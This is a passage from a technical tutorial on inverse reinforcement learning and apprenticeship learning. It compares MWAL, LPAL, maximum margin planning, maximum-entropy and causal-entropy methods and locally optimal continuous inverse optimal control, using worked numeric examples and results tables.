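In the example, with T = 10,000, the planner first returns D, which earns 0.65 under equal weights while A and B earn 0.5. D leads by more on the second feature, so weight shifts slowly to the first. After 2,369 rounds, the first weight passes 2/3 and the planner returns A. Because A is far behind on the second feature, one round of A reverses the weight shift from eight rounds of D, and from then on the planner returns A once every nine rounds. These are the right proportions, but the final mixture also includes the long opening run of D, so it guarantees 0.125 rather than 0.133.

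A round costs about as much as a round of the 2004 projection method, so Syed and Schapire's main claim about speed is that their algorithm needs fewer rounds. If the planner is exact and μ_E is known, their analysis gives

$$T\ge\frac{9\ln k}{2\,(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}$$

for a gain within ε of v\*. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of k, whereas the 2004 theorem has k log k and the sharper analysis of the projection method has k.

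For 15 features and an error of a tenth of the largest possible total, the new formula gives about 1,200 rounds, against 11,000 from the 2004 theorem and 1,500 from the sharper analysis. But the constant in the formula appears to be too small. The proof in Syed's *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (2010) shrinks the gains to a quarter of their size so that they fit between 0 and 1, but doesn't scale the error back up afterwards. Correcting this multiplies the number of rounds by 16, to about 19,500. The new bound is then worse for 15 features but still much better for 10,000 features, with about 66,000 rounds against a million.

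MWAL can also run without an expert. The designer sets μ_E to zero, and the apprentice looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed reward. In the example, it takes D with probability 10/11 and B with probability 1/11, which gives 0.636 of each feature. With the expert present, it mixed D with A, because the expert has more of the first feature and the apprentice must beat the expert on that feature too. The apprentice therefore uses the demonstrations only as a standard to beat, not to infer which weights are more likely.

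### Results from a driving game

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection method in a small driving simulator with three features. Avoiding contact with other cars and staying off the grass each score 1/2, and the three speeds score 1/2, 3/4 and 1. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions, while another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection method matched both experts on every measure. The table compares the experts with MWAL.

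| Demonstrations | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

MWAL more than halved the fast expert's collisions, but its apprentice still hit a car every two seconds, whereas the apprentice with no expert hit none. Syed explains that the true reward might depend only on speed, in which case an apprentice that slowed down would do worse than the expert. The apprentice therefore has to match the expert's good score on one feature, even if the expert did too badly on other features to get it.

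The bad expert is much like the "nasty" driver that Abbeel and Ng wanted their learner to copy. MWAL cannot copy such a driver, because the designer has assumed in advance that collisions are not good. The same recorded drives could come from an incompetent demonstrator, in which case the designer should prefer MWAL, or from one who wants to hit cars, as in a demolition derby, in which case matching gives the right behaviour.

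Worst-case reasoning does not fully explain why MWAL produced a medium-speed driver in the last row. A slow driver who avoids all collisions and stays on the road earns 1/2 per step on every feature. A medium-speed driver earns 3/4 for speed but still only 1/2 on the other two features, so both drivers have the same worst case.

### A single linear program

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the repeated planning with one linear program, which they call LPAL. It is possible because the adversary's best reply always puts all the weight on one feature, so the apprentice needs to check only k rewards. In the example, the program looks for the largest g for which some set of action probabilities satisfies

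$$p_A+0.7\,p_D-0.6\ge g,\qquad p_B+0.6\,p_D-0.4\ge g$$

In a task with many steps, the unknowns are x(s,a), the discounted number of times the apprentice takes action a in state s. They have to be consistent with the dynamics. If α(s) is the probability of starting in s, then for every state

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\alpha(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}x(s',a)\,P(s\,|\,s',a)$$

The left side is the discounted time spent in state s, and the right side counts starts in s and transitions into it. Any non-negative solution describes a policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a) divided by the sum of x(s,a') over all actions a'. LPAL therefore returns a single stationary policy rather than a mixture of policies.

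Syed and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 95 percent of an optimal expert's value on grids like those in the 2004 paper. On the largest grid, 256 × 256 cells with 64 regions, LPAL took 589 seconds and the faster version of MWAL took 1,470. On a 48 × 48 grid where every cell was its own region, LPAL took 11 seconds and MWAL took 1,402. The reported speedup of "two orders of magnitude" therefore comes from tasks with very many features, and the advantage was much smaller elsewhere. LPAL also needs a table of transition probabilities and a variable for every state and action, which rules it out for very large tasks, while MWAL can use any planner.

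LPAL did worse than MWAL when the expert was far from optimal. Syed and colleagues built three experts for the driving game, each perfect on one feature and mediocre on the other two, and scored the learned policies under 10,000 random sets of weights.

| Expert | Expert's average reward | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest, but often off the road and in collisions | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| No collisions, but slow and off the road | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
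| Always on the road, but slow and in collisions | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

These averages are puzzlingly high. The best possible totals are 10 for speed and 5 for each other feature, so weights drawn uniformly from all sets that sum to one should give an average of at most 6.67. Syed and colleagues must have scaled or drawn the weights differently, but the ranking is the same for all three experts.

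Two methods with the same guarantee can differ so much because the game can have many solutions. If an expert is perfect on one feature, the adversary can put all the weight on that feature, and then no policy can beat the expert. This makes v\* zero for all three experts. Every policy that is at least as good as the expert on each feature, including the expert's own, is then an equally good solution, and a linear-programming solver may return any of them.

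Syed's thesis suggests that MWAL breaks such ties well because it tends towards "lexicographic" solutions, which make the smallest lead as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. This would also explain the medium speed in the earlier experiment. But Syed proves this tendency only under extra conditions, including that the optimal leads on all the features differ, and only speculates that it explains the driving results. The proof also implies that, when the leads differ, the last policy MWAL finds is good enough by itself after enough rounds. The example with D shows why the leads must differ. The two leads are equal there, so the last policy is A in one case out of nine, and A alone can earn 0.4 less than the expert.

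### If the signs are unknown or wrong

Syed and Schapire overstate the case when they call their results a "strict improvement" on those of Abbeel and Ng (2004), because the guaranteed gain depends on an assumption that Abbeel and Ng did not make. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, show that the two approaches solve the same problem for different sets of rewards. In both, the learner minimises its worst-case shortfall from the expert over the rewards in the set. If the set contains all weight vectors of length at most 1, the learner has to match the expert, but if the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, it can do better.

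A designer who does not know a feature's sign can give the learner both the feature and its negative. If the apprentice leads the expert on one, it trails by the same amount on the other. In the example, D leads by 0.1 and 0.2 on the original features and trails by those amounts on the negated ones, so the adversary can impose a loss of 0.2. Since one lead in each pair is zero or negative, the guaranteed gain cannot exceed zero, and the apprentice can reach zero only by matching the expert on every such feature. MWAL then becomes a matching method that minimises the largest gap in any single feature. Zahavy and colleagues describe MWAL in general this way in their 2021 paper, but the description fits only the version with negated features.

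One unknown sign is enough to remove the guaranteed gain, though the apprentice may still do better on the other features. If only the first feature's sign is unknown, the apprentice has to accumulate exactly 0.6 of that feature. A mixture of six parts D to one part B does this and accumulates 0.657 of the second feature, compared with the expert's 0.4. The adversary can still put all the weight on the first feature, so v\* is zero, but the apprentice does better than the expert under most rewards.

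If the designer gives a feature the wrong sign, the apprentice can do worse than the expert. Suppose the true reward is −1 for each unit of the second feature and 0 for the first. The mixture of D and A accumulates 0.533 of the second feature and earns −0.533. The expert earns −0.4, as would any learner that matched it. Despite the wrong sign, the apprentice may still do better than the expert if the first feature matters more. With true weights of 0.7 and −0.3, the same mixture earns 0.053 more than the expert.

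The demonstrations can't correct a wrong sign. If a driver goes slowly because the passengers get carsick, MWAL treats the low speed as a poor score to improve on. At γ = 0.9, switching from slow to medium speed raises the speed total from 5 to 7.5 but makes the passengers carsick. Neither sign suits following distance, because the best distance is in the middle. Even with separate features for near, medium and far, the designer must know the sign of each or settle for matching the expert.

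The units of the features also matter. Syed asks whether an apprentice would drive faster if the designer measured speed in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour, and proves that such changes can alter the game's solution. In the example, halving the scale of the first feature changes the best mixture from 89 to 80 percent D. In the original units, the apprentice's leads become 0.16 and 0.08 instead of 0.133 each. It still beats the expert on both features, but the designer's choice of scale determines how the gain is divided between them. A learner that matches the expert exactly doesn't have this problem, because equal totals stay equal in any units.

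## Experts who make mistakes: maximum margin and maximum entropy

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds whether the expert is good or mediocre. But when the expert is mediocre, many mixed policies can match the same feature expectations, and their 2004 method has no criterion for choosing among them.

Take actions A (1, 0), B (0, 1) and C (0, 0) again, and replace D with an action AB that has both features, (1, 1). If the expert's feature expectations are (0.6, 0.3), both of these mixtures match them:

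| | A | B | C | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mixture | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Second mixture | 30% | 0% | 40% | 30% |

Any share of AB from 0 to 30 percent works if the other shares adjust. The max-margin method ends with the first mixture if it starts from B and with the second if it starts from C. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that nobody had proposed a way to resolve this ambiguity.

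This expert is also not optimal for any useful reward, because some single action earns more than the expert unless both weights are zero. Most people are like this expert, since they sometimes choose a slightly worse route for no reason that a simple reward could capture.

### Maximum margin planning

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) worked on outdoor robots that plan routes over a map of costs. They looked for weights that would make an ordinary planner reproduce a teacher's route, without claiming that the teacher was really maximising a reward.

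Let f(y) be the feature totals of a route y, and let yᵢ be the teacher's route in example i. The loss Lᵢ(y) measures how much y differs from yᵢ, for instance by counting the map cells that y enters and yᵢ doesn't. In its simplest form, the learner solves

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2+\frac1n\sum_i \xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot f(y_i)+\xi_i\ge w\cdot f(y)+L_i(y)\;\text{ for every route } y$$

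The teacher's route must outscore each alternative by a margin of at least that alternative's loss. A route that enters two wrong cells must score at least 2 lower than the teacher's, and one that enters 50 must score at least 50 lower. If every route had the same margin, the learner would have to separate the teacher's route from a nearly identical one by as much as from an absurd one. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which example i misses its margin. It allows for imperfect demonstrations, but the objective penalizes it.

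The learner doesn't need to list all the routes. In each round, it adds the loss to the reward map, which makes the wrong cells more attractive, and runs a fast planner on the result. It then shifts the weights towards the features of the teacher's route and away from those of the planner's route. If the planner chooses the teacher's route despite the added loss, the learner has achieved the margin. Each example can have its own map, start and destination, whereas Abbeel and Ng's method was designed for demonstrations in a single MDP.

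In one experiment, the learner received a satellite image and a single demonstrated path. When the path followed a road, the learner planned along roads in another part of the image, and when the path stayed under the cover of trees, it planned through trees. A second experiment used laser data from a helicopter. A classifier trained to predict the teacher's next move was right 70 to 85 percent of the time, yet its paths were poor, which is consistent with a cloned policy's errors compounding. Costs learned from regions that a trainer had labelled by hand also led to worse paths than maximum margin planning did. The evidence is mostly pictures, plus one graph of the loss on unseen terrain.

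The method can fail completely when the expert is inconsistent. Suppose that in 100 demonstrations of the four-action task the expert takes A 42 times, B 12 times, C 28 times and AB 18 times, again averaging (0.6, 0.3). Let the loss be 1 for any action other than the demonstrated one. With zero weights, every demonstration misses its margin by 1. If the learner gives one action a lead of x over the runner-up, demonstrations of that action miss by at least 1 − x, and all the others by at least 1 + x. Each action accounts for less than half of the demonstrations, so any such lead raises the average shortfall. The best weights are therefore zero, and a planner that uses them may choose any action. This is an extreme case of a weakness that Ziebart and colleagues identified. The method does badly when no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

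### Choosing the least committed distribution

Ziebart and colleagues returned to matching feature expectations but added a rule for choosing among the distributions that match. They model the expert as a probability distribution over trajectories and pick the matching distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), which measures how spread out a distribution is. Jaynes proposed this rule in 1957. It favors some trajectories over others only as far as matching the feature totals requires.

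With a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint, the learner maximises

$$-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)+\theta\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau)f(\tau)-\mu_E\Big)+\nu\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau)-1\Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to p(τ) to zero gives log p(τ) = θ·f(τ) + ν − 1. The multiplier ν only has to make the probabilities add up to one, so

$$p(\tau)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_\tau\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))$$

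The multipliers θ act as reward weights. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. Z is the partition function.

To find θ, the learner maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Their average log-likelihood is θ·μ_E − log Z(θ), and differentiating log Z gives the model's own feature expectations:

$$\nabla_\theta=\mu_E-\sum_\tau p(\tau)f(\tau)$$

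The gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's feature expectations minus the model's. The likelihood has a single peak, where the two match, so the search cannot get stuck on a lower one. The update in maximum margin planning has a similar form, but it subtracts the features of one planned route rather than an average over all routes.

In the four-action task, zero weights make every action equally likely, so the model's feature expectations are (0.5, 0.5) and the gradient is (0.1, −0.2). Following the gradient raises the first weight to 0.41 and lowers the second to −0.85. The model then takes A with probability 0.42, B with 0.12, C with 0.28 and AB with 0.18. This is the only distribution of the maximum-entropy form that matches the expert's averages. Its entropy is 1.28, compared with 0.90 and 1.09 for the two mixtures in the table. The two features are independent in this distribution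 because the expert's averages don't show how often the features occur together. The model also reproduces the inconsistent demonstrations from which maximum margin planning learned nothing.

The performance guarantee applies to this random policy, not to a planner that maximises the learned reward. Such a planner would always take A. If the true reward depended only on the second feature, the planner would receive nothing, while the expert and the random policy would both receive 0.3 times that feature's weight.

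Maximum entropy selects one reward, but the weights also depend on which actions the designer counts as separate options. The second weight is negative although the expert chooses actions with that feature 30 percent of the time, because a driver choosing evenly among the four actions would do so 50 percent of the time. If the designer lists B twice, as two indistinguishable actions, the same feature expectations lead to weights of 0.62 and −1.15.

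An expert can also be too consistent for the model. If the expert always takes A, the model can push the probability of A toward 1 only by making the weights ever larger. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for sampling error in the feature averages amounts to penalizing large weights, which keeps them finite.

### Summing over every route

With four actions, Z is a sum of four terms. For a drive with a two-way choice at each of 100 junctions, Z has one term for each of about 10³⁰ possible routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the routes by working backwards from the destination. For each place, the program multiplies each exit's weight by the total already computed for the place it leads to, then adds the results. An exit's share of this sum is the probability of taking it. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each road, and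 from those the model's feature expectations.

The sum of the routes' weights can be infinite if routes can contain loops. Suppose there are two ways around a block, each with a cost of 0.5. Another lap doubles the number of routes but multiplies each route's weight by only e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. The combined weight of the routes with a given number of laps therefore grows by a factor of about 1.21 with each extra lap, even though every lap wastes time.

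Random dynamics are harder to handle. In this case, the 2008 paper multiplies exp(reward) by the probability of the chance events along the trajectory, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. For example, a driver might choose between a safe road with reward 1 and a shortcut whose reward is 4 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The safe road has weight e¹ = 2.72 and the shortcut 0.2e⁴ + 0.8 = 11.72, so the model predicts that the driver takes the shortcut 81 percent of the time, although its average reward is only 0.8. The model also gives the shortcut a 93 percent chance of success when taken, instead of 20 percent, because it treats chance outcomes as if the driver could choose them.

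The error distorts the learned reward as well as the predictions. A driver who chooses by average reward, with the usual randomness, would take this shortcut 45 percent of the time. A learner that knows the other two rewards and uses the 2008 approximation would infer from this behaviour that the reward for success is 1.96, not 4.

The remedy is causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the driver's choices, given what the driver knows when making each one. As Gleave and Toyer explain, ordinary entropy also counts the randomness of the environment and so rewards actions with uncertain outcomes. Maximising causal entropy leads to the recursion

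$$Q(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$$

and to action probabilities of exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). This is the noisy expert from the discussion of reward ambiguity, with λ = 1. The average over chance events is now taken inside the exponential, so the shortcut's weight is e^0.8 = 2.23 against 2.72 for the safe road, which gives the correct 45 percent. The gradient is still the expert's feature expectations minus the model's, and the two versions agree when nothing is random.

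### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the original version on a road network, where actions have predictable results, such as a left turn leading to the road on the left. Their model of Pittsburgh had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions. GPS units had recorded 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on 7,403. The 22 features covered road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. The model used a single set of weights for all drivers and destinations. To save computation and limit loops, it considered only a fixed class of reasonably good routes.

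Each method received a trip's origin and destination and predicted the route. The table's last column gives the average log probability of a real route for the methods that can compute it.

| Method | Distance shared with real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based model, likeliest route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
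| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The action-based model applies the exponential rule at each junction, using the value of the best route after each turn. Suppose there are three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The action-based model gives the separate route a probability of 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third, because the shared road's total includes both routes that use it.

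Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. It improved on the fastest route by 6.4 percentage points of matched distance, but on the action-based model by only about one point. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the drivers' preferences, which both models do. Maximum entropy had a clearer advantage in the probabilities, with a typical real route about 2.9 times as likely as under the action-based model.

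The program can also use these probabilities to estimate where a driver is going. For each possible destination, it combines how likely the route so far would be with how common that destination is. If a cab is heading west, for example, an eastern suburb becomes a less likely destination.

### Several goals, or one that changes

The taxi model treated 25 drivers as one noisy expert with one reward, which can misrepresent all of them. For example, feature expectations of (0.6, 0.3) could come from ten people, of whom six always take A, three always take B and one always takes C. None of them takes AB, but the maximum-entropy model assigns it a probability of 18 percent.

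One remedy is to sort the demonstrations into groups while learning a reward for each group. The program estimates how likely each demonstration is to belong to each group, refits the groups' rewards, and repeats. Babes-Vroman and colleagues developed such a method in 2011. It still assumes that a person keeps the same goal throughout a demonstration.

*A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Capturing Evolving Student Pedagogical Strategies* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption in a study of 221 university students who used a program for learning probability. On ten problems, the students chose whether to work alone, work with the program or read a worked example. The researchers treated 89 students as experts because their test results stayed in the top group or moved up at least one group. Their method, THEMES, cuts each student's run into segments with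 similar learning states, described by 130 features, and then groups the segments by the decisions made in them. The researchers trained it on data from earlier semesters and used it to predict choices in later ones. AUC in the table measures ranking accuracy, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Method | Assumption about the student's goal | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | None | 0.366 | 0.523 |
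| EDM | One goal for everyone | 0.656 | 0.801 |
| EM-EDM | Several goals, fixed within a run | 0.705 | 0.847 |
| THEMES | Several goals, which can change | 0.763 | 0.879 |

Energy-based distribution matching (EDM) fits a policy to recorded data without further interaction. Trained on data from only 18 students in one semester, THEMES reached an AUC of 0.899 on the next group. The cloning baseline did little better than guessing among three options, which suggests a poor fit, so comparing THEMES with EDM and EM-EDM is more informative.

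The study shows that allowing several policies within a run improves prediction, but it is much weaker evidence that students' rewards change. A student with one fixed goal may want a worked example while confused and prefer to work alone later, and THEMES forms its segments from such changes in learning state. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they offer little interpretation of the changing rewards, and they did not test whether a program that followed the learned policies would teach students better. The selected students may also have done well for reasons unrelated to these choices.

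### Information that the recording leaves out

An expert can also look inconsistent because the recording is incomplete, as with the driver who moved left for cyclists the designer had not recorded. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the data omit blood pressure. A maximum-entropy learner would infer that B is worth log 3 = 1.10 more than A and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time, although every decision was correct.

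Benac and colleagues assume instead that the experts acted nearly optimally, and ask how much information would have to be missing for that to be true. Their program first uses the causal model to learn one reward from the recorded data. It then keeps this reward fixed and adds a separate adjustment for each run, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments few and small. They use the average size of the adjustments to measure the missing information.

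In simulated navigation tasks, one hidden two-way choice required adjustments of size 1.2, and two independent hidden choices required 2.7. When the same hidden fact decided both turns, the size was 1.1, so it rose with the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions affected. The researchers also applied the method to hospital records of treatment for low blood pressure in intensive care, hiding some of the recorded variables from the learner.

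| Variables available to the learner | Actions matched, one reward | Actions matched, with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.79% | 90.21% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.24% | 90.66% | 13.56 |
| All recorded variables | 63.22% | 89.41% | 5.63 |

The adjustments shrink when the learner gets useful variables and barely change when it gets unhelpful ones, as they should. The program fits each patient's adjustment to the same treatment decisions it then has to explain, so the jump to about 90 percent is less impressive than it looks. The size of the adjustments also can't be used to distinguish missing information from real mistakes or disagreements between doctors. A hospital could use it to decide whether to collect better data, but not to show that its doctors were right.

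### Combining demonstrators who each know part of the task

Sometimes the designer knows that all the demonstrators are imperfect and roughly how imperfect they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses that knowledge instead of a model of noise. For each demonstrator, the designer specifies a limit ε on how far their total reward falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

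In the four-action task, suppose one demonstrator always takes A and another always takes B. Suppose also that the absolute values of the weights add up to 1 and that each demonstrator's reward is at most 0.5 below that of the best action. Only two pairs of weights meet both conditions, (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). The best action is AB under the first pair, though nobody demonstrated it, and C under the second. From the rewards that meet the conditions, Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the demonstrators outperform a known bad policy by the most on average. If that policy is C, the learner selects (0.5, 0.5) and takes AB. Maximum entropy applied to the pooled demonstrations would give weights of zero.

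They tested the idea on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one portal and otherwise walked. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best total under the learned reward (lower is better). As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method. With maximum entropy it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method assigned high rewards to the long walks that nearly everyone took. When later demonstrators knew progressively more portals, until the last one knew them all, the shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002 with their method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy.

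A test with a small language model used arithmetic problems and five demonstrators who could each use one of five tools correctly. The learned score was higher for the right answer than for a nearly right one in 64 percent of comparisons with one demonstrator and 75 percent with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32 percent, worse than the 50 percent that a constant reward would get.

Both tests suit the method, since each new demonstrator knows something the earlier ones didn't and the demonstrators' mistakes are systematic, whereas maximum entropy treats errors as random. The method also depends heavily on the limits the designer declares. In the four-action task, no reward satisfies both limits if they are set to 0.4 for each demonstrator, and every reward does if they are set to 1. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose limit and tightening it while checking performance on separate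 data, which requires some other way to recognise good behaviour.

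## Learning from demonstrations that are only locally optimal

The maximum-entropy model treats an expert's mistakes as random slips, but an expert can also carry out a poor plan consistently and well. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a bad route. Their method learns a reward from such a drive by comparing it only with slight variations of it.

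Suppose two roads lead around a lake, and a driver takes the south road, which takes 20 minutes, instead of the north road, which takes 15. Steering a little further left or braking a little later would make the trip worse, and a path halfway between the two roads runs through the water. The drive is locally optimal because no small change to it earns more reward, but it isn't globally optimal because the north road earns more. Let u be the list of all the driver's actions and r(u) the total reward they earn. At a smooth local optimum, the slope of r is zero and r does not curve upward in any direction.

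A maximum-entropy learner compares the drive with every alternative, including the north road, which is five minutes faster. If each minute of driving reduces the reward by one, the model predicts that the driver will choose the north road e⁵, or about 148, times as often as the south road. To explain even a few drives along the south road, the learner has to change the reward, perhaps by adding a reward for the view or reducing the penalty for time. A learner that ignores the north road doesn't need either change to explain the same drives.

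Engineers often plan movements in a similarly local way, using trajectory optimisation. This method starts from a rough plan and improves it in small steps until no small step helps, so it can get stuck on the south road. That is a drawback when finding the best plan, but Levine and Koltun argue that it can be an advantage when inferring a reward, because people may find it easier to demonstrate a well-executed movement than the best possible one.

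### Too many alternatives to add up

Locality also solves a computational problem. Under the maximum-entropy model, the probability of the demonstrated actions from a starting state x₀ is

$$P(u\,|\,x_0)=\frac{e^{r(u)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int e^{r(\tilde u)}\,d\tilde u$$

For the taxi drivers, the partition function Z was a sum over routes. Steering angles and pedal positions vary continuously, so here Z is an integral over every possible list of actions ũ.

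A driver who sets the wheel and pedals ten times a second for ten seconds chooses 200 numbers. A program that tried only ten values for each number would have to sum over 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences. The backward calculation that Ziebart and colleagues used on the road network avoids listing the routes, but it has to compute a value for every state. On a flat road, a car's state includes at least six numbers: two for position, two for velocity, and one each for heading and rate of turn. With 100 values for each, there are 10¹² states. A robot arm with eight joints has an angle and a speed for each joint, so ten values for each give 10¹⁶ states. The program has to repeat the calculation each time it changes the reward weights.

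Finer grids and more joints make this worse, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. More than a decade after the 2012 paper, *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the partition function as the main computational challenge for maximum-entropy methods in large or continuous tasks.

### Deriving the likelihood

Levine and Koltun replace the total reward with a simpler function that matches it near the demonstration. Let g be the gradient of r at the demonstrated actions u, and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For another list of actions ũ = u + δ, the second-order Taylor expansion is

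$$r(u+\delta)\approx r(u)+\delta^{T}g+\tfrac12\,\delta^{T}H\delta$$

Put this into the formula for P. The factor $e^{r(u)}$ appears in both the numerator and the integral, so it cancels:

$$P(u\,|\,x_0)\approx\left[\int e^{\,\delta^{T}g+\frac12\delta^{T}H\delta}\,d\delta\right]^{-1}$$

The height of the reward at the demonstration has dropped out, and only its slope and curvature remain. The next step is to complete the square in the exponent:

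$$\delta^{T}g+\tfrac12\,\delta^{T}H\delta=\tfrac12\,(\delta+H^{-1}g)^{T}H(\delta+H^{-1}g)-\tfrac12\,g^{T}H^{-1}g$$

The last term doesn't depend on δ, so it comes out of the integral. What is left is the integral of a Gaussian centred at δ = −H⁻¹g. If −H is positive definite, meaning that the reward curves downward in every direction, that integral equals $(2\pi)^{d/2}|-H|^{-1/2}$, where d is the number of entries in u and the vertical bars denote the determinant. Inverting and taking the logarithm gives the approximate log-likelihood:

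$$L=\tfrac12\,g^{T}H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log|-H|-\tfrac d2\log 2\pi$$

The learner looks for the reward with the highest L. With several demonstrations, it adds up their values of L.

Because H is negative definite, the first term is at most zero. If the reward were exactly quadratic, the expert could gain $-\tfrac12 g^{T}H^{-1}g$ by moving to the peak, so this term subtracts the reward that the expert missed. When the gradient is small, the demonstration is near a peak and the term subtracts little.

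The second term grows as the peak becomes steeper. On a steep peak, small changes to the actions lower the reward a lot, so the expert is likely to stay close to the top, and the model assigns a high probability to a demonstration there. When the reward is nearly flat, the expert could have done almost anything, so the model assigns a lower probability to any particular demonstration.

This second term also excludes the zero reward, which satisfied Ng and Russell's condition for every expert. A reward of zero everywhere makes the gradient zero, so the first term is as good as it can be, but it also makes the Hessian zero, so log|−H| is minus infinity. A learner that checked only whether the gradient vanished would accept the zero reward. *Inverse Optimal Control for Deterministic Continuous time Nonlinear Systems* describes a related method that relies on such first-order conditions, and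 methods of this kind need a separate rule, such as fixing one of the weights, to rule it out.

### A reward with two peaks

Consider a task with a single action u, a number between −10 and 10, and a reward with two peaks:

$$r(u)=\theta_1e^{-(u-1)^2/2}+\theta_2e^{-(u-5)^2/2}$$

The expert demonstrates the task twice, choosing 0.8 and 1.2. Both actions are close to the peak at 1 and far from the one at 5.

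Set θ₂ to zero for now. At u = 0.8 the gradient is 0.196θ₁ and the second derivative is −0.941θ₁. At u = 1.2 the gradient has the opposite sign and the curvature is the same. Each demonstration therefore contributes

$$L=-0.0204\,\theta_1+\tfrac12\log\theta_1-0.95$$

As θ₁ rises, the first term falls because the expert loses more reward by missing a higher peak, and the second term rises. Their slopes cancel where 0.0204 = 1/(2θ₁), which gives θ₁ ≈ 24.5.

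With that weight, the gradient at 0.8 is 4.8 and the second derivative is −23.04. The quadratic peaks at 0.8 + 4.8/23.04 = 1.008, very close to the true peak. The Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1/√23.04 = 0.208, so the demonstration is one standard deviation from the centre. The learner has set the height of the peak so that the model's random variation is about as large as the expert's.

If the expert is twice as accurate, the learned weight θ₁ is about four times as large. For demonstrations at 0.9 and 1.1, θ₁ is about 99.5. If both demonstrations are exactly 1, the gradient is zero for every θ₁, and each demonstration adds ½ log θ₁ − 0.92 to the log-likelihood. This rises without limit as θ₁ grows, so there is no best value for θ₁ unless the designer adds a penalty on large weights. The exact maximum-entropy likelihood has the same problem, as it did for the expert who always took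 action A.

The table compares L with the exact log-likelihood as θ₂ varies and θ₁ stays at 24.5. The exact log-likelihood is easy to compute for a single action. Both are sums over the two demonstrations. They can be positive because they are logarithms of probability densities, which can exceed 1.

| Far peak, θ₂ | Approximate log-likelihood L | Exact log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.299 | 0.36 |
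| 20 | 0.298 | 0.33 |
| 24.5 | 0.297 | −1.03 |
| 30 | 0.297 | −10.5 |
| 50 | 0.295 | −49.9 |

L barely changes, because the far peak adds almost no slope or curvature at 0.8 or 1.2. The exact likelihood falls sharply once the far peak is higher than the near one. When the peaks are equal, the exact model assigns half of the probability to demonstrations near 5, so each demonstration near 1 becomes half as likely. When θ₂ is 50, it assigns practically all of the probability to demonstrations near 5.

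If the expert never considered actions near 5, the collapse is misleading, and L avoids it. But if the expert knew about both peaks and chose the one at 1, the demonstrations are evidence that the other peak is no higher, and L discards that evidence. Levine and Koltun acknowledge this drawback. Their method always assumes that demonstrations are only locally optimal, so it learns less from globally optimal ones than a method that uses their global optimality.

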